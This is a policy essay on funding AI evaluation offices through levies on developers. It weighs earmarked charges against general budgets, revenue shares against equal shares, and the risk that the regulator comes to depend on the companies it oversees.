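Earmarking a levy means reserving its revenue for a particular purpose. New York does this by tying the charge to the cost of administering the RAISE Act. A government could instead put the money into its general budget and decide each year how much to spend on evaluation.

The best argument for earmarking is that evaluation needs steady money. Specialists who could work for an AI company are unlikely to join an institute that may lose its funding next year. Test environments such as AISI's Zero Energy also take months to build. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to license verifiers and allow it to halt dangerous development, but it leaves the funding for later. If Congress then didn't fund the staff, the department could do neither.

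Earmarking also makes developers pay for the supervision their products require, so that supervision doesn't take money from schools or hospitals. Developers may accept a charge more readily if they see it pays for faster or more competent reviews.

The main objection to these levies is that the regulator comes to depend on the companies it oversees. Making the charge compulsory limits that risk, since a developer that refuses to pay its share of New York's charge loses the right to operate there. Developers could still leave the state together, or lobby lawmakers to attach conditions to the money. Such conditions can shape a regulator's work, as the deadlines that came with American drug review fees did.

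With so few developers, the departure of one can greatly increase what the others pay. In the example of the $10 million office, the largest developer pays 40% of the budget under revenue shares. If it left New York, the others' payments would rise by two thirds. They would press the state to cut the budget, and DIGIT would have a reason to keep its largest contributor happy. With equal shares, the same departure would raise the others' payments by a quarter. Equal shares therefore make the office less dependent on the largest company, though they cost small companies more.

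An earmarked levy fixed at 0.2% of developers' revenue brings in twice as much if that revenue doubles, whether or not there are more dangers to look for. If revenue collapses, the evaluators lose their income while dangerous models remain in use. Charging for actual costs avoids both problems, but it lets the regulator decide how much it needs. The New York act sets no ceiling on the charge, so developers are likely to ask for one. A ceiling based on profit would exempt developers that are losing money.

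A legislature could fix the evaluators' budget for several years, charge developers whatever is needed to meet it, and cover any shortfall from general taxation. Evaluators would then receive the same amount regardless of what they found or whether a large developer left. Developers could still lobby the legislature when the budget eventually came up for review, but they couldn't punish a particular finding by getting the next year's budget cut.
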